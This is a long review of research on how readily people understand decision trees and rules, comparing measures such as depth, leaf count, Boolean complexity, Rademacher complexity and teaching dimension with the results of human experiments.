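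The network participants used was much simpler than the one the researchers had trained. When participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on the task. This is good evidence that people find small trees easier to work through than networks. But the experiment tested only one size of each kind of model, and the analysis covered time and opinions, not accuracy, so it doesn't show at what size a tree would lose its advantage.

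In another experiment, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, approximated a model that predicts the risk of diabetes with a tree of 31 nodes and with a much shorter list of rules. They gave both to 46 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and asked them questions such as what a particular patient's risk was, or for which group of patients quitting smoking would reduce the predicted risk. The students answered significantly more questions correctly with the tree than with the list.

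The largest reported difference came from a question about patients who take medication for arthritis. With the list, students had to realize that only the first three lines mattered for these patients, and 65% did. With the tree, 91% answered the corresponding question correctly. A rule in a list applies only if no earlier rule did, so the sixth line has five unstated conditions, which a tree would show as branches. A reader who counts only the lines of the list will therefore underestimate how much she has to keep in mind.

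Bastani and colleagues had to change the answer options to fit each model, so the students did not answer identical questions about the two models. For the cart and pole, they compared a tree of 15 nodes with a smaller set of unordered rules and found no significant difference. Two of the three questions in that part were about a property of the whole model, such as whether its action depends on the cart's position. Few other experiments have had people check a model in this way, although it is closer to an auditor's job than classifying a single case.

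### Defining new concepts

A tree can become shallower if its builder defines a new feature, such as the sum of two partners' incomes, but the reader then has to learn and remember what the feature means.

Research on rules suggests that complexity can be a considerable burden on users. A 2018 study by Narayanan and co-authors, cited in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023), found that more complex rules made people slower and less satisfied. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage and co-authors, 2019), a follow-up, separated different kinds of complexity. People used sets of rules to predict a system's response, verify a suggested response, or decide whether a change in the inputs would alter the answer. Newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated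 variables did, across tasks and subjects.

This is a problem for depth as a proxy, since depth counts a test on a newly defined concept the same as a test on a familiar feature. That doesn't mean builders should avoid such concepts. A bank clerk already knows what "household income" means, so it may take her no effort to learn, while an invented score would have to remove many tests to be worth learning. These experiments did not compare trees of different depths, so they don't show how many levels a new concept has to remove.

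### Preferring one explanation and understanding another

The ratings and the performance measures largely agreed in the animal survey, where people rated the questions they answered slowly as difficult. In other experiments, the two did not agree.

In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2022), Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues asked 231 people to predict what a simulated car would do on a highway. Participants first watched the car drive for a minute and made four predictions from short videos. They then made four more with an explanation of the car's policy, the rule that determines its actions. Each person received the explanation in one of four forms: a decision tree, a text, a simplified text with indentation, or a program made of if-else statements.

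The tree helped most with prediction. People who had the tree got an estimated 1.1 or so more of the last four predictions right than those who had the ordinary text, and about 1.3 more than those who had the simplified text. But participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree.

All four forms described the same policy, so the policy's complexity can't explain these differences. The best form also depended on the reader, as people with little experience of computer science improved more with the simplified text than with the tree, on a score that also included their confidence. Some people found the program discouraging, and one called it "functionally useless". A company that chose the most popular format could leave many users worse at predicting what the car will do, and giving everyone the tree could serve beginners poorly.

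Each participant saw only one form, so the usefulness ratings for the tree and the text come from different groups of people. Someone who had tried both might have rated them differently. The experiment also did not vary the size of the tree, so it can't show whether people would have preferred a smaller tree to the text.

Sivaprasad and colleagues varied size in a study of explanations for heart disease risk. They analysed the answers of 49 people, most of them under 30, who each saw five patients with the model's predictions. For two patients, the explanation was local and gave only the conditions on that patient's path through a tree. For two others, it was global and listed all the tree's rules for high risk, followed by the one that applied. For the fifth patient, a standard method called SHAP listed the features that had raised the predicted risk.

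The local and global explanations each came in an easy and a hard version. The easy trees had 6 leaves, and the hard ones had 9 and 10. After reading each explanation, participants marked the features that they thought mattered to the model. The researchers counted a mistake for each feature that a participant wrongly marked or left out. They also asked for agreement with the statement that the participant understood "how the model would behave for another patient". Both measures run from 0 to 1:

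| Explanation | Leaves in the tree | Error in marking features | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, easy | 6 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Local, hard | 9 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Global, easy | 6 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Global, hard | 10 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The error rose significantly from the easy to the hard version of each explanation, but the ratings did not change significantly. People who read the hard global explanation made the most mistakes and gave the highest average rating for understanding. The researchers set every tree's depth at 4, so a difference in depth is unlikely to explain the extra mistakes.

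Besides leaf count, another possible reason is that the hard explanations contained conditions that contradict common beliefs about health, which the researchers introduced with the words "even if". About half or more of the participants failed to mark the features in these conditions. Many also confused the different measures of cholesterol. The study shows that people can fail to notice their own mistakes, but it can't separate the effect of a larger tree from the effect of confusing wording.

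The comparison between local and global explanations is also a problem because the correct answer was the set of features on one path for a local explanation, but every feature in the tree for a global one. Someone who read a global explanation and marked only the features that mattered for the patient described would have scored badly, even if she had understood that patient's case.

The averages also hide opposite preferences. When the researchers grouped participants by their answers, 11 people strongly preferred local explanations, while 16 strongly preferred global ones but criticized the wording. The remaining 22 also rated global explanations highest, but by a smaller margin, and made more mistakes with them than the group of 16 did. The researchers found no pattern in gender, employment, student status, native language or ethnicity that would explain the preferences.

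People with different goals may want different explanations. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, give the example of a predicted house price. A seller may want to know how to raise it, while an estate agent may want to know why it differs from her own estimate. The researchers gave 32 laypeople cards showing 12 forms of explanation, including rules and trees, and worked with them to design explanations for decisions about health, safety, finance and education. Interviews and card sorting can show what people want from an explanation, but they don't measure whether people can use the explanations they choose.

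People can also find an explanation convincing for reasons that have little to do with how easy it is to follow. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2020) collected about 3,000 judgements of rules from online workers. The workers showed no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains they weakly preferred longer ones. The length of a rule corresponds to the depth of a leaf in a decision tree, so this result goes against the idea that people more readily accept explanations from shallow trees.

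The paper connects its results with biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone. A longer rule may seem better supported because it mentions more facts, even when some of its conditions are redundant. But a plausible rule is not necessarily easy to understand. Someone may find a rule with six conditions convincing and still take longer to apply it than a rule with two.

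### Using a model from memory

In most of these experiments, readers could see the model throughout. A nurse or a salesperson may have to apply a rule from memory, which places different requirements on the rule's form.

*Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 16 students and a set of film ratings, averaged over groups of viewers such as male students in their twenties in the early 1980s. Participants had to decide whether a group's average was among the highest, above average or below average. Half used a decision tree of depth 7 with ten leaves for the highest ratings. The other half used ten short patterns, such as "male students", which the researchers' own program had produced.

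Participants first answered six questions with the tree or the patterns in view, then six others from memory. Eight people answered in each condition, so the reported accuracies can be converted to counts out of 48. Participants correctly judged whether a group was among the highest in 38 answers with the tree in view and in 30 from memory. With the short patterns, the count fell only from 41 to 38. Fourteen of the 16 participants preferred the patterns when they saw both.

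The same study compared five patterns with ten. When people could see the patterns, they gave 40 correct answers with ten patterns and 37 with five. When they worked from memory, they gave 32 correct answers with ten patterns and 37 with five. The best size for a model that people can look at may therefore be too large for one they have to remember.

These numbers are small, and the differences between the groups may partly reflect who was in them. The experiment also used only one tree, so it doesn't show that the tree's depth caused the trouble. The tree's tests included negations and comparisons such as "later than", whereas the patterns only named values. A tree of depth 7 with simpler tests might have been easier to remember, and a depth-3 tree with awkward cut-offs might have been just as hard.

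### Noticing a model's mistakes

Someone who can predict what a model will do may still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw a model's price estimates for New York apartments and then made their own. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either how it combined them or only its output.

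Participants who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model predicted its output better than other participants did, but they did not follow its estimates more closely. People who could see how a model worked were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. A simple model that people can simulate is therefore not necessarily safer for them to use.

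The models in these experiments were weighted sums, so the results are about the number of features, not tree depth. The participants also judged one apartment after another. Someone who examines a whole model before anyone uses it has a different task, and a tree may help her more.

Bastani and colleagues describe a diabetes tree that classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several other diagnoses, including a fungal infection of the nails. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that patients who had them were more likely to have seen a doctor recently, and that the doctor may have advised them on how to reduce their risk. The data fitted this explanation, because among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those who had not previously visited a doctor had a higher risk than those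 who had. A hospital that relied on the model could have withdrawn preventive care from patients who needed it.

This example involves one physician and one tree, so we can't tell from it how often people would find such problems or how large a tree they could check. The physician recognized the mistake because the tests had medical names and because he or she already knew which diseases are related. With coded names, the fungal infection would have looked like any other feature.

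## Experiments in which people learn concepts from examples

In most of the experiments on reading models, participants could see the model. Psychologists have also studied how easily people work out a concept from labelled cases, as a trainee might learn a bank's lending rule by watching which applications it accepts. Many of these experiments cover whole families of concepts, so we can compare the concepts' order of difficulty for people with their order by depth, leaf count or another measure.

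### Six types of concept

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a study of concepts defined over eight objects that differ in three yes/no features. The objects might be black or white, square or triangular, and large or small. There are 70 possible concepts that contain exactly four of the eight objects, but Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, explains that they fall into only six types. "Black objects" and "small objects", for example, are the same type, because one turns into the other if we swap colour and size.

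| Type | Example of a concept | Depth of the smallest tree | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | 1 | 2 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 2 | 4 |
| III | Large black objects and small squares | 2 | 4 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the features black, square and large | 3 | 6 |
| V | Black objects except the small triangle, plus the small white triangle | 3 | 6 |
| VI | Objects with an odd number of the features black, square and large | 3 | 8 |

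Shepard and his co-authors counted the mistakes people made before they could classify the objects reliably. People found type I easiest, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest.

We can work out the smallest trees by hand. Type I needs only one question, about colour. For every other type, the first answer can't settle whether an object belongs to the concept, because it leaves four objects, and if the concept contained all or none of them, it would be type I. Each answer must therefore lead to another question, so these trees have at least four leaves. Four are enough for type II, where we ask about colour and then shape, and for type III, where we ask about size and then about colour for large objects or shape for small ones. Types IV and V need six leaves whichever question comes first. Type VI is the earlier rule "an odd number are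 there" with three features instead of five, so every path has to ask all three questions, which gives eight leaves.

Of the 15 possible pairs of types, people find one type harder than the other in 12. Depth orders nine of these pairs correctly and ties the other three: II with III, and VI with both IV and V. Leaf count separates type VI from types IV and V, so it orders 11 pairs correctly, but it still ties types II and III. Piltaver and colleagues' survey also favoured leaf count over depth. But both measures rate type III as simpler than types IV and V, although people found all three about equally hard.

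The VC dimension can't rank the six concepts in the table, because a class with only one concept has dimension 0 whatever the concept is. We could instead give each type the dimension of the class that contains all its versions. Type I has six versions, one for each value of each feature. These shatter two objects that differ in colour but have the same size, since the colour rules give them different labels and the size rules give them the same label. Shattering three objects would take eight versions, so the dimension is 2. Type VI has only two versions, "an odd number" and "an even number", so its dimension is 1. By this measure, Type VI, which people find hardest, would be simpler than Type I, which they find easiest.

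### When type II loses its advantage

Later experiments have confirmed that type I is easy, but type II's place in the order of difficulty has varied more. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* describes a 2012 online replication with 38 people for each type. Participants saw one object at a time, chose category A or B, and learned whether they were right. They continued until they had made no mistakes in 32 trials or had completed 240.

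Most people learned type I within 48 trials. The error rate for type II was closer to those for types III, IV and V than it had been in an earlier laboratory replication, but the number of trials people needed still suggested that type II was slightly easier to learn. A large share of the online participants never mastered the harder concepts.

How easily people learn a concept also depends on the objects. In *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, Kurtz compared type II with type IV and found that the advantage of type II did not replicate when people couldn't easily separate the objects into features. When he increased the number of features, people learning type II were more likely than those learning type IV to reach a demanding standard of accuracy, but they made more mistakes along the way.

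These two results are compatible because a learner can do fairly well on type IV without finding the rule. If she calls every black object a member, she is right about six of the eight objects. The same shortcut works with shape or size. For type II, any rule based on one feature classifies only four objects correctly, which is no better than guessing. Someone learning type II may therefore make many mistakes until she discovers the rule and then make none.

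In *Pastry phonotactics*, Moreton and Pertsova found that people learning sound patterns had more trouble with type II than with types III and IV. Type II was still harder than higher-numbered types when the researchers replaced the sounds with visual analogues. They attribute the order of difficulty for sounds to people adding up evidence from several separate features instead of learning explicit rules.

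Tree depth can fit this second order if we allow the tree to make mistakes, as Bressan and colleagues do in their definition of approximation. Suppose all eight objects are equally common and an error of 25% is acceptable. Then types III, IV and V need only depth 1, while type II needs depth 2 and type VI needs depth 3. If we allow no mistakes, type II needs no more depth than type III, IV or V. Which concept is simpler can therefore depend on whether the learner accepts some mistakes.

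An average error rate can also hide two groups of learners. In another paper, Moreton and Pertsova count a split between near-perfect "solvers" and "non-solvers" close to chance as a sign that people are looking for explicit rules, citing a 2013 study by Kurtz and co-authors. If half the participants solve a concept and the other half guess, the average accuracy is 75%, although nobody performs at that level and only the solvers could state the correct rule. The average is also 75% if everyone relies on a single feature of a type IV concept, but then nobody could state the rule.

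The abstract of *Pigeon category learning (2019)* notes that structural complexity alone could not explain why people do so well on type II, and that researchers have since treated this good performance as a hallmark of rule use. But people don't always find the rule. In *Learning Type I and Type II regularities* (2025), participants made three category decisions in a row, and a type II rule connected the answers. They learned no better than a control group whose sequences followed no rule, and did not apply the rule to new items. A tree that predicts the third answer from the first two has depth 2 and four leaves, like the tree for black squares and white triangles. The study changed only how people encountered the features, which neither depth nor leaf count takes into account.

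### Boolean complexity

Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), proposed instead that Boolean complexity explains the order of the six types. The Boolean complexity of a concept is the number of variables in its shortest logical formula, counting repeats. "(Black and square) or (black and triangular)" contains four variables, counting repeats, but it is equivalent to "black", so its complexity is 1. "(Black and square) or (white and triangular)", a type II concept, has no shorter equivalent using only "and", "or" and "not", so its complexity is 4.

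Feldman tested the idea on 41 types of concept with three or four features and two to four members. His 215 participants learned to recognize imaginary species of amoeba that differed in the number, size, shape and shading of their nuclei. For each species, they saw all the examples in the upper half of a screen and all the non-examples in the lower half for 10 to 20 seconds, depending on the number of members. They then saw every amoeba again in random order and judged whether it belonged to the species.

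Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. Within the six families of concepts that Feldman compared, complexity explained between 37% and 98% of the variation in performance. The highest figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because two of the families contain only three types each, and a straight line can fit three points well by chance.

Feldman also tested most concepts in a reversed version, where the larger group of amoebas was labelled "examples". People did worse on these versions, although reversing the labels doesn't change the Boolean complexity. Complexity and this labelling effect together explained about half the variation across all conditions. The effect is a problem for the other measures too, because swapping the labels on a tree's leaves changes neither its depth nor its leaf count. The effect may also explain why earlier studies found "and" easier to learn than "or".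 Two features give four kinds of object, of which "black and square" includes one and "black or square" includes three.

For the six types, Feldman gave complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the human order exactly. However, he used approximate methods to shorten the formulas. In *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Vigo (2006) used a more thorough procedure and found shorter formulas for some types. According to Vigo's later paper, nine of Feldman's 41 values were too high.

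Feldman's formula for type III corresponds to "(black and not both triangular and small) or (white and square and small)", in which variables appear six times. But "(large and black) or (small and square)" describes the same four objects with four appearances. Type IV also has a shorter formula, "(black and (square or large)) or (square and large)", with five. The corrected Boolean complexities of types I to VI are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Types II and III therefore wrongly come out as equally simple, as they do with leaf count.

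The values also depend on which logical words the formula may use. If "exactly one of" is allowed, type II needs only two mentions and type VI only three, for instance "either large or exactly one of black and square, but not both". Type III still needs four, so type VI, the hardest for people, would count as simpler than type III. We would need a separate reason to think that people build concepts from "and", "or" and "not" but find "exactly one of" more complicated.

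Vigo proposed a measure that starts by finding, for each feature, the share of a concept's members that would still be members if we reversed that feature. In type II, reversing size keeps every black square and white triangle in the concept, while reversing colour or shape removes all of them, so the shares for size, colour and shape are 1, 0 and 0. In type III, each share is one half. Vigo treats the three shares as coordinates and measures their distance from zero, which is 1 for type II and about 0.87 for type III.

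| Type | Leaf count | Feldman's complexity | Corrected complexity | Vigo's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| III | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.87 |
| IV | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0.87 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.71 |
| VI | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0.00 |

A greater distance means a simpler concept, so this measure separates type II from type III. It also makes type V slightly harder than types III and IV. But Vigo designed the measure to explain an order of difficulty that was already known. That order also changes with the objects and the task, so it can't confirm any fixed ranking of formulas. Experiments on new families of concepts, with several kinds of object, would be a stronger test.

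### Learning random labels

Unlike depth, leaf count and Boolean complexity, which describe a single concept, the VC dimension describes the class of concepts from which a learner chooses. One could therefore define a person's VC dimension as the size of the largest set of items that the person can shatter, meaning learn under every possible labelling. *Human Rademacher Complexity* (Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, 2009) concludes that this would be hard to measure. To show that people can shatter a set of ten items, an experimenter would have to test 1,024 labellings. To show that they can't shatter any set of 11, the experimenter would have to rule out every such set, and there may be infinitely many. *Three Assertions about Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2013) also calls the VC dimension "too brittle" for this purpose, because it depends on finding just one set that people can shatter.

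They instead measured Rademacher complexity, which is how well a learner or class fits random labels on average. For one person and n items, the score is the absolute difference between the number of right and wrong answers, multiplied by 2/n. Someone who gets eight of ten random labels right scores 1.2. A perfect score is 2, and someone who gets half the labels right scores 0. Because the measure is an average over random samples, an experimenter can estimate it from a small group.

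Eighty students took part, in eight groups of ten. Half of the groups saw computer-generated shapes that ranged from spiky to smooth. The others saw English words that an earlier group of students had rated as emotionally very positive or very negative, such as "joy" and "funeral". Each student had three minutes to study a sheet of 5, 10, 20 or 40 items, each marked A or B at random. The researchers did not tell the students that the labels were random. The students then solved ten arithmetic problems, which kept them from rehearsing the list, and labelled the same items in a new order. Their only instruction was to use what they had learned.

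Scores fell as the number of items rose. Students could fit the labels of five items well, with average scores of about 1.6 for shapes and 1.8 for words. With 40 items, the averages were about 0.3 and 0.7. In each domain, nine of the ten students with five items described a rule they thought explained the labels. One believed the shape categories depended on whether a shape faced downward. With 40 items, about half the students said the labels seemed random.

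Words produced significantly higher scores than shapes for 10, 20 and 40 items. The students knew much more about words, which gave them more ways to connect the items that shared a label. Some looked for a property such as tasting good. One student made up a story in which a queen sits in a meadow before a grenade is thrown, and a conflict and skulls follow, so that A meant "after" and B meant "before". This knowledge makes it easier to find a rule, even when the labels follow none. In the animal survey, people preferred trees with meaningful names, but familiar names may also make it easier to invent a reason for an arbitrary split.

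To interpret the scores as the complexity of a class, Zhu and colleagues assume that all students can draw on the same hypotheses and that each uses the best one available. Under these assumptions, the true value is, with 95% confidence, within 0.27 of the estimate for 40 items and within 0.77 for five. The scores also partly reflect memory and study time. Students had 36 seconds per item with five items but 4.5 seconds with 40. Zhu and colleagues reply that both learning and memory contribute to how people assign labels, and that the shape and word groups had the same number of items to remember. They accept that study time, instructions and motivation should probably be part of the measure.

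### Real tasks and an empty bound

Rademacher complexity, written R, limits the difference between a learner's error on the examples she has studied and her error on new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + R/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Zhu and colleagues checked this on another 40 students, who learned real categories from 5 or 40 examples and then classified 100 new items. In the first shape task, one category was the smoother half of the range and the other was the spikier half. In the second, one category was the middle of the range and the other was both ends. One word task divided words by emotion, and the other by whether they had more than five letters. Each row of the table averages the individual results of five students, and the last column gives the bound on the difference between the two errors with δ at 0.05.

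| Task | Examples | Error on examples | Error on new items | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes: smooth or spiky | 5 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.35 |
| Shapes: smooth or spiky | 40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Shapes: middle or ends | 5 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| Shapes: middle or ends | 40 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Words: emotion | 5 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Words: emotion | 40 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
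| Words: length | 5 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 1.43 |
| Words: length | 40 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

The bound held for all 40 students, but it could not have failed for the 20 students with five examples, because their bounds were at least 1 and an error rate can't be higher than 1. With five examples, the last term of the formula alone is 0.55, so even a learner with an R of zero would get a bound worse than guessing.

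With 40 examples the bound is informative, but it doesn't show which task is harder. The two shape tasks have the same bound because R depends on the items, how often each occurs and the number of examples, but not on the correct labels. Yet students made more than twice as many mistakes on new shapes when the category was the middle of the range. Tree size does differ between the tasks. A tree that divides the range once has depth 1 and two leaves, while one that picks out the middle has depth 2 and three leaves.

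Depth can't explain the difference between the word tasks, since each needs only one question. After five examples, students were wrong about 28% of new words when the category depended on emotion and 51% when it depended on length. Most people probably think of a word's meaning before they think of counting its letters. One student in the length task decided that the category was "things you can go inside", which fitted all five of her examples. (The averages for emotion with 40 examples are misleading, because two students got more than 60% of the studied words wrong and the other three made almost no mistakes.)

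The average difference between the two errors was 0.03 for 40 shapes, 0.08 for 40 words, 0.16 for five shapes and 0.40 for five words. The measured complexities increase in the same order. Zhu's 2013 slides describe the match as nice but not predicted by the theory, which only limits how large the difference can be. Human Rademacher complexity may therefore be a useful warning that people will see patterns that aren't there. It measures how flexible the learner is with a kind of material, so a high value doesn't mean that a particular rule is hard to understand.

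### Teaching dimension

The VC dimension describes learning from random examples, but people who explain a rule can choose their examples. The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of labelled examples that rules out every other concept in the class. The teaching dimension of a class is the largest teaching dimension of any concept in it. A teacher can convey a threshold on a list of numbers of any length with two examples, the largest number below the threshold and the smallest number above it.

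Zhu compares learning a threshold from a teacher with two other ways of learning it. With random examples, the error falls roughly as 1/n. If the learner chooses which cases to ask about, she can halve the remaining range with each question, so the error falls roughly as 1/2^n. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 1% takes about 100 random examples, 7 questions, or 2 examples from a teacher. The VC dimension is the same in all three situations.

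A class can have a low VC dimension and a high teaching dimension. Suppose a building has n rooms and at most one contains a fault. The class has one concept for each room, plus the empty set for the case of no fault. Its VC dimension is 1, because no concept contains two rooms. A teacher can identify a faulty room with one example, by pointing to it. But the teaching dimension is n, because to show that there is no fault she has to show every room, since any room she leaves out could be the faulty one.

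A class with a high VC dimension can also be easy to teach. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Suppose a class has one rule for each set, and each rule also has its own extra question, to which the answer is yes under that rule and no under all the others. The class shatters the ten original questions, so its VC dimension is 10. Yet any rule can be taught with a single example, its extra question with the answer yes.

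The number of examples needed also depends on what the learner assumes about the teacher. Suppose applicants have 20 yes/no features and the rule is "young and employed". Under the standard definition, the teacher needs four examples. She can show two accepted applicants who share only these two features, an applicant refused only for not being young, and one refused only for not being employed. In a model by Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), learners can rely on the teacher to choose helpful examples, so two examples are enough for any rule of this kind, whatever the number of features. A cooperative learner could reason that if other features had mattered, the teacher would not have varied them.

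### How people choose examples

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), tested whether people teach as the theory recommends by asking 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable and marked each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then showed photographs to the robot, using as few as they felt necessary. The robot only moved its gaze and learned nothing, but participants did not know this.

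According to the standard definition, the best teacher would show the two objects closest to the boundary between the categories, but none of the 31 participants started there. Twenty began with the object they considered most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with some other object away from the boundary. On average they used about eight examples. Fourteen people alternated in some way between clear cases, moving towards the boundary, and another 14 mostly worked along the ruler from one end to the other. The remaining three, all in a group that could speak freely, showed only graspable objects and explained to the robot why each one was graspable. When the researchers asked why they had avoided the boundary, most participants said they wanted to start with clear examples.

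Khan and colleagues argue that this can be good teaching if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Two objects close to the boundary have almost the same graspability but may differ in colour, weight or age, so a learner could easily think that the category depends on one of these. A toothbrush and a building differ as much as possible in graspability, so the learner is more likely to think that the category depends on that.

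They tested the idea in a mathematical model where the learner picks at random from all the one-feature rules that fit the examples. If graspability is the only feature, two examples at the boundary reduce the expected error almost to zero, while two extreme examples leave it at 25%. With nine irrelevant features, the boundary examples leave the error at 50%, no better than guessing, while the extreme examples reduce it to about 44% if the irrelevant features differ by typical amounts. As the learner sees more examples, fewer irrelevant features continue to fit, and the best examples move closer to the boundary.

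The model therefore predicts that people will start at the boundary when there are no irrelevant features. Zhu later reported that 56% of 32 people did so in a task with lines. This supports the explanation, though lines and household objects differ in more than the number of features.

The standard teaching dimension assumes that the learner already knows the class of possible rules. The participants who taught the robot seem to have worried about an earlier problem, getting the learner to consider the right feature.

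### Excess capacity

Researchers who expect people to understand only simple rules often assume that human learning has a limited capacity. Feldman, for example, concluded that the more people can compress a concept, the better they learn it. *Excess Capacity Learning* argues instead that people use more representational resources than a task needs. It uses machine learning results to show that a learner with excess capacity can still predict well. It also reviews existing experiments and argues that excess capacity explains why people both memorize individual observations and notice general patterns in them.

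The results for five shapes fit this view. Students could match most random labels of five shapes, so the bound on their errors was useless. But this flexibility didn't stop them from choosing a good rule when the categories were smooth and spiky. After five examples, they classified 89% of new shapes correctly. With five words and a category based on length, the same flexibility led students to rules that were no better than guessing.

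The two views make different predictions about what people remember. Someone who has learned that a concept consists of the black objects needs to remember only the colour. If she has compressed the concept, she should have trouble recalling which objects she saw. If she has excess capacity, she may remember many of the objects as well as the rule. An experimenter could test this by asking participants about individual objects after they have mastered the rule. Correct answers would reveal knowledge that the depth of the smallest tree doesn't predict.

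## How researchers and practitioners apply the measures

Researchers who develop new methods for building decision trees can call the trees interpretable without testing whether people understand them. They limit the size of the trees and report counts of some of their parts. Recent papers differ in which parts they count and where they set the limits.

### What researchers count

The usual measures are depth and the number of nodes. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) used 165 data sets to test claims about greedy programs such as CART, which pick one test at a time, and optimal ones, which search for the most accurate tree within a size limit. The results supported the claims that optimal trees are 1–2% more accurate on new cases at the same depth limit of up to four, and that they offer a better trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.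 Interpretability here means small size, as the paper calls trees comprehensible "provided the trees are small". Greedy trees usually stayed close to the optimal depth, so the alarm panel discussed earlier, where a greedy program misses the shallowest tree, seems to be an exception.

If a smaller count is better, a builder can improve a tree's score by putting more into each node. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, replace the single cut-off at a node with a curve over one feature. A case goes left if the curve is at or below zero at the case's value of that feature, and right otherwise. One node could send everyone under 25 or over 70 to the left, which takes two tests in an ordinary tree. In their toy example, an ordinary tree needs six tests and a depth of 4, while a tree with curves needs two nodes and a depth of 2. They also use rules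 that alternate between yes and no along a single feature to prove that there is no limit to how many nodes a curve can save.

These alternating rules resemble the sine waves that gave a one-parameter family infinite VC dimension. If a curve could take any form, a single node could label any set of distinct values in any way, so even trees of depth 1 would have infinite VC dimension. In practice, the program builds each curve from an internal decision tree, and readers see the result as a plot. Upadhya and Cohen argue that such plots are easy to read, and that a feature's effect is harder to follow when the feature appears repeatedly along a path. Their argument is plausible for a curve that crosses zero twice, but a curve that crosses zero a hundred times would also count as one node.

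Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, count what a reader meets on the way to a decision. Their trees choose the next action of a robot arm. A vision system turns the camera image into scores between 0 and 1 for concepts such as "bread inside microwave", and the tree compares these scores with cut-offs. They set the maximum depth at 7 for all four tasks and reported these averages over repeated runs:

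| Task | Concepts used | Tests in the tree | Average tests per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 5.4 | 8.0 | 3.23 |
| Heating bread | 5.6 | 12.6 | 3.81 |
| Preparing a cola | 8.4 | 17.6 | 4.09 |
| Brewing coffee | 14.0 | 55.4 | 5.84 |

The same depth limit allowed trees of very different sizes. The coffee tree has about seven times as many tests as the tree for fruit and snacks, yet an average decision takes less than twice as many. An operator can find out why the robot opened the microwave by following one path, but an inspector approving the coffee tree has to check all 55 tests. Question depth predicted response times in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, and average path length is also closer to question depth than maximum depth is.

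Wen and colleagues show how someone could use a path to correct a mistake. In one case, the robot should have closed the microwave, but the tree's output was to open it. The bread was inside, but the score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the cut-off of 0.578. When the researchers changed this score to 1, the tree gave the right action. To find the faulty score, they looked for a leaf with the right action whose path shared the most tests with the wrong one, then checked the last shared test. This method requires knowing the right action, and because the researchers did the diagnosis themselves, the example doesn't show how well an operator would do it.

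Schwartz and colleagues build trees that can pass difficult cases to a black box. They measure interpretability by coverage, the share of cases that the tree classifies itself. The builder sets a penalty, λ, for each case that the tree passes on. Suppose 100 cases reach a leaf, where the best single label would be wrong for 20 of them and the black box is wrong for 5. Keeping the cases gives a penalty of 20 and passing them on gives 5 + 100λ, so passing them on is better only if λ is below 0.15. Over 15 data sets, one of their methods averaged about 86% accuracy when the tree had to classify at least a quarter of the cases, and about 84% when it had to classify at least three quarters.

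A tree with a thousand leaves would score perfectly on coverage alone if it decided every case, so Schwartz and colleagues also penalize each leaf. In their comparison, an extra leaf had to bring a benefit at least as large as that of reducing the error rate by one percentage point.

A small tree that decides every case can still mislead its readers. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, therefore report the accuracy of a tree's worst leaf. In a tree they built from the COMPAS data on reoffending, readers could take one leaf to mean that defendants under 23 with up to three prior offences will reoffend within two years, but 40% of the new cases in that leaf did not. On another data set, they compared two trees with similar overall accuracy. The worst leaf was right 57.1% of the time in one tree and 86.5% in the other. Depth and leaf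 count can't detect this difference, because they don't depend on how often each leaf is right.

### Where the limits come from

These papers also give different reasons for their limits:

| Source | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues | Depth 4 | The tree fits on an A4 page, and each leaf keeps enough cases to train a further model |
| Wen and colleagues | Depth 7 | It balanced performance and interpretability in their tests |
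| Schwartz and colleagues, for bird photographs | Depth 8 | There are 200 species, and a tree of depth 7 has at most 128 leaves |
| Upadhya and Cohen | Three branches per node | It keeps the tree sparse |

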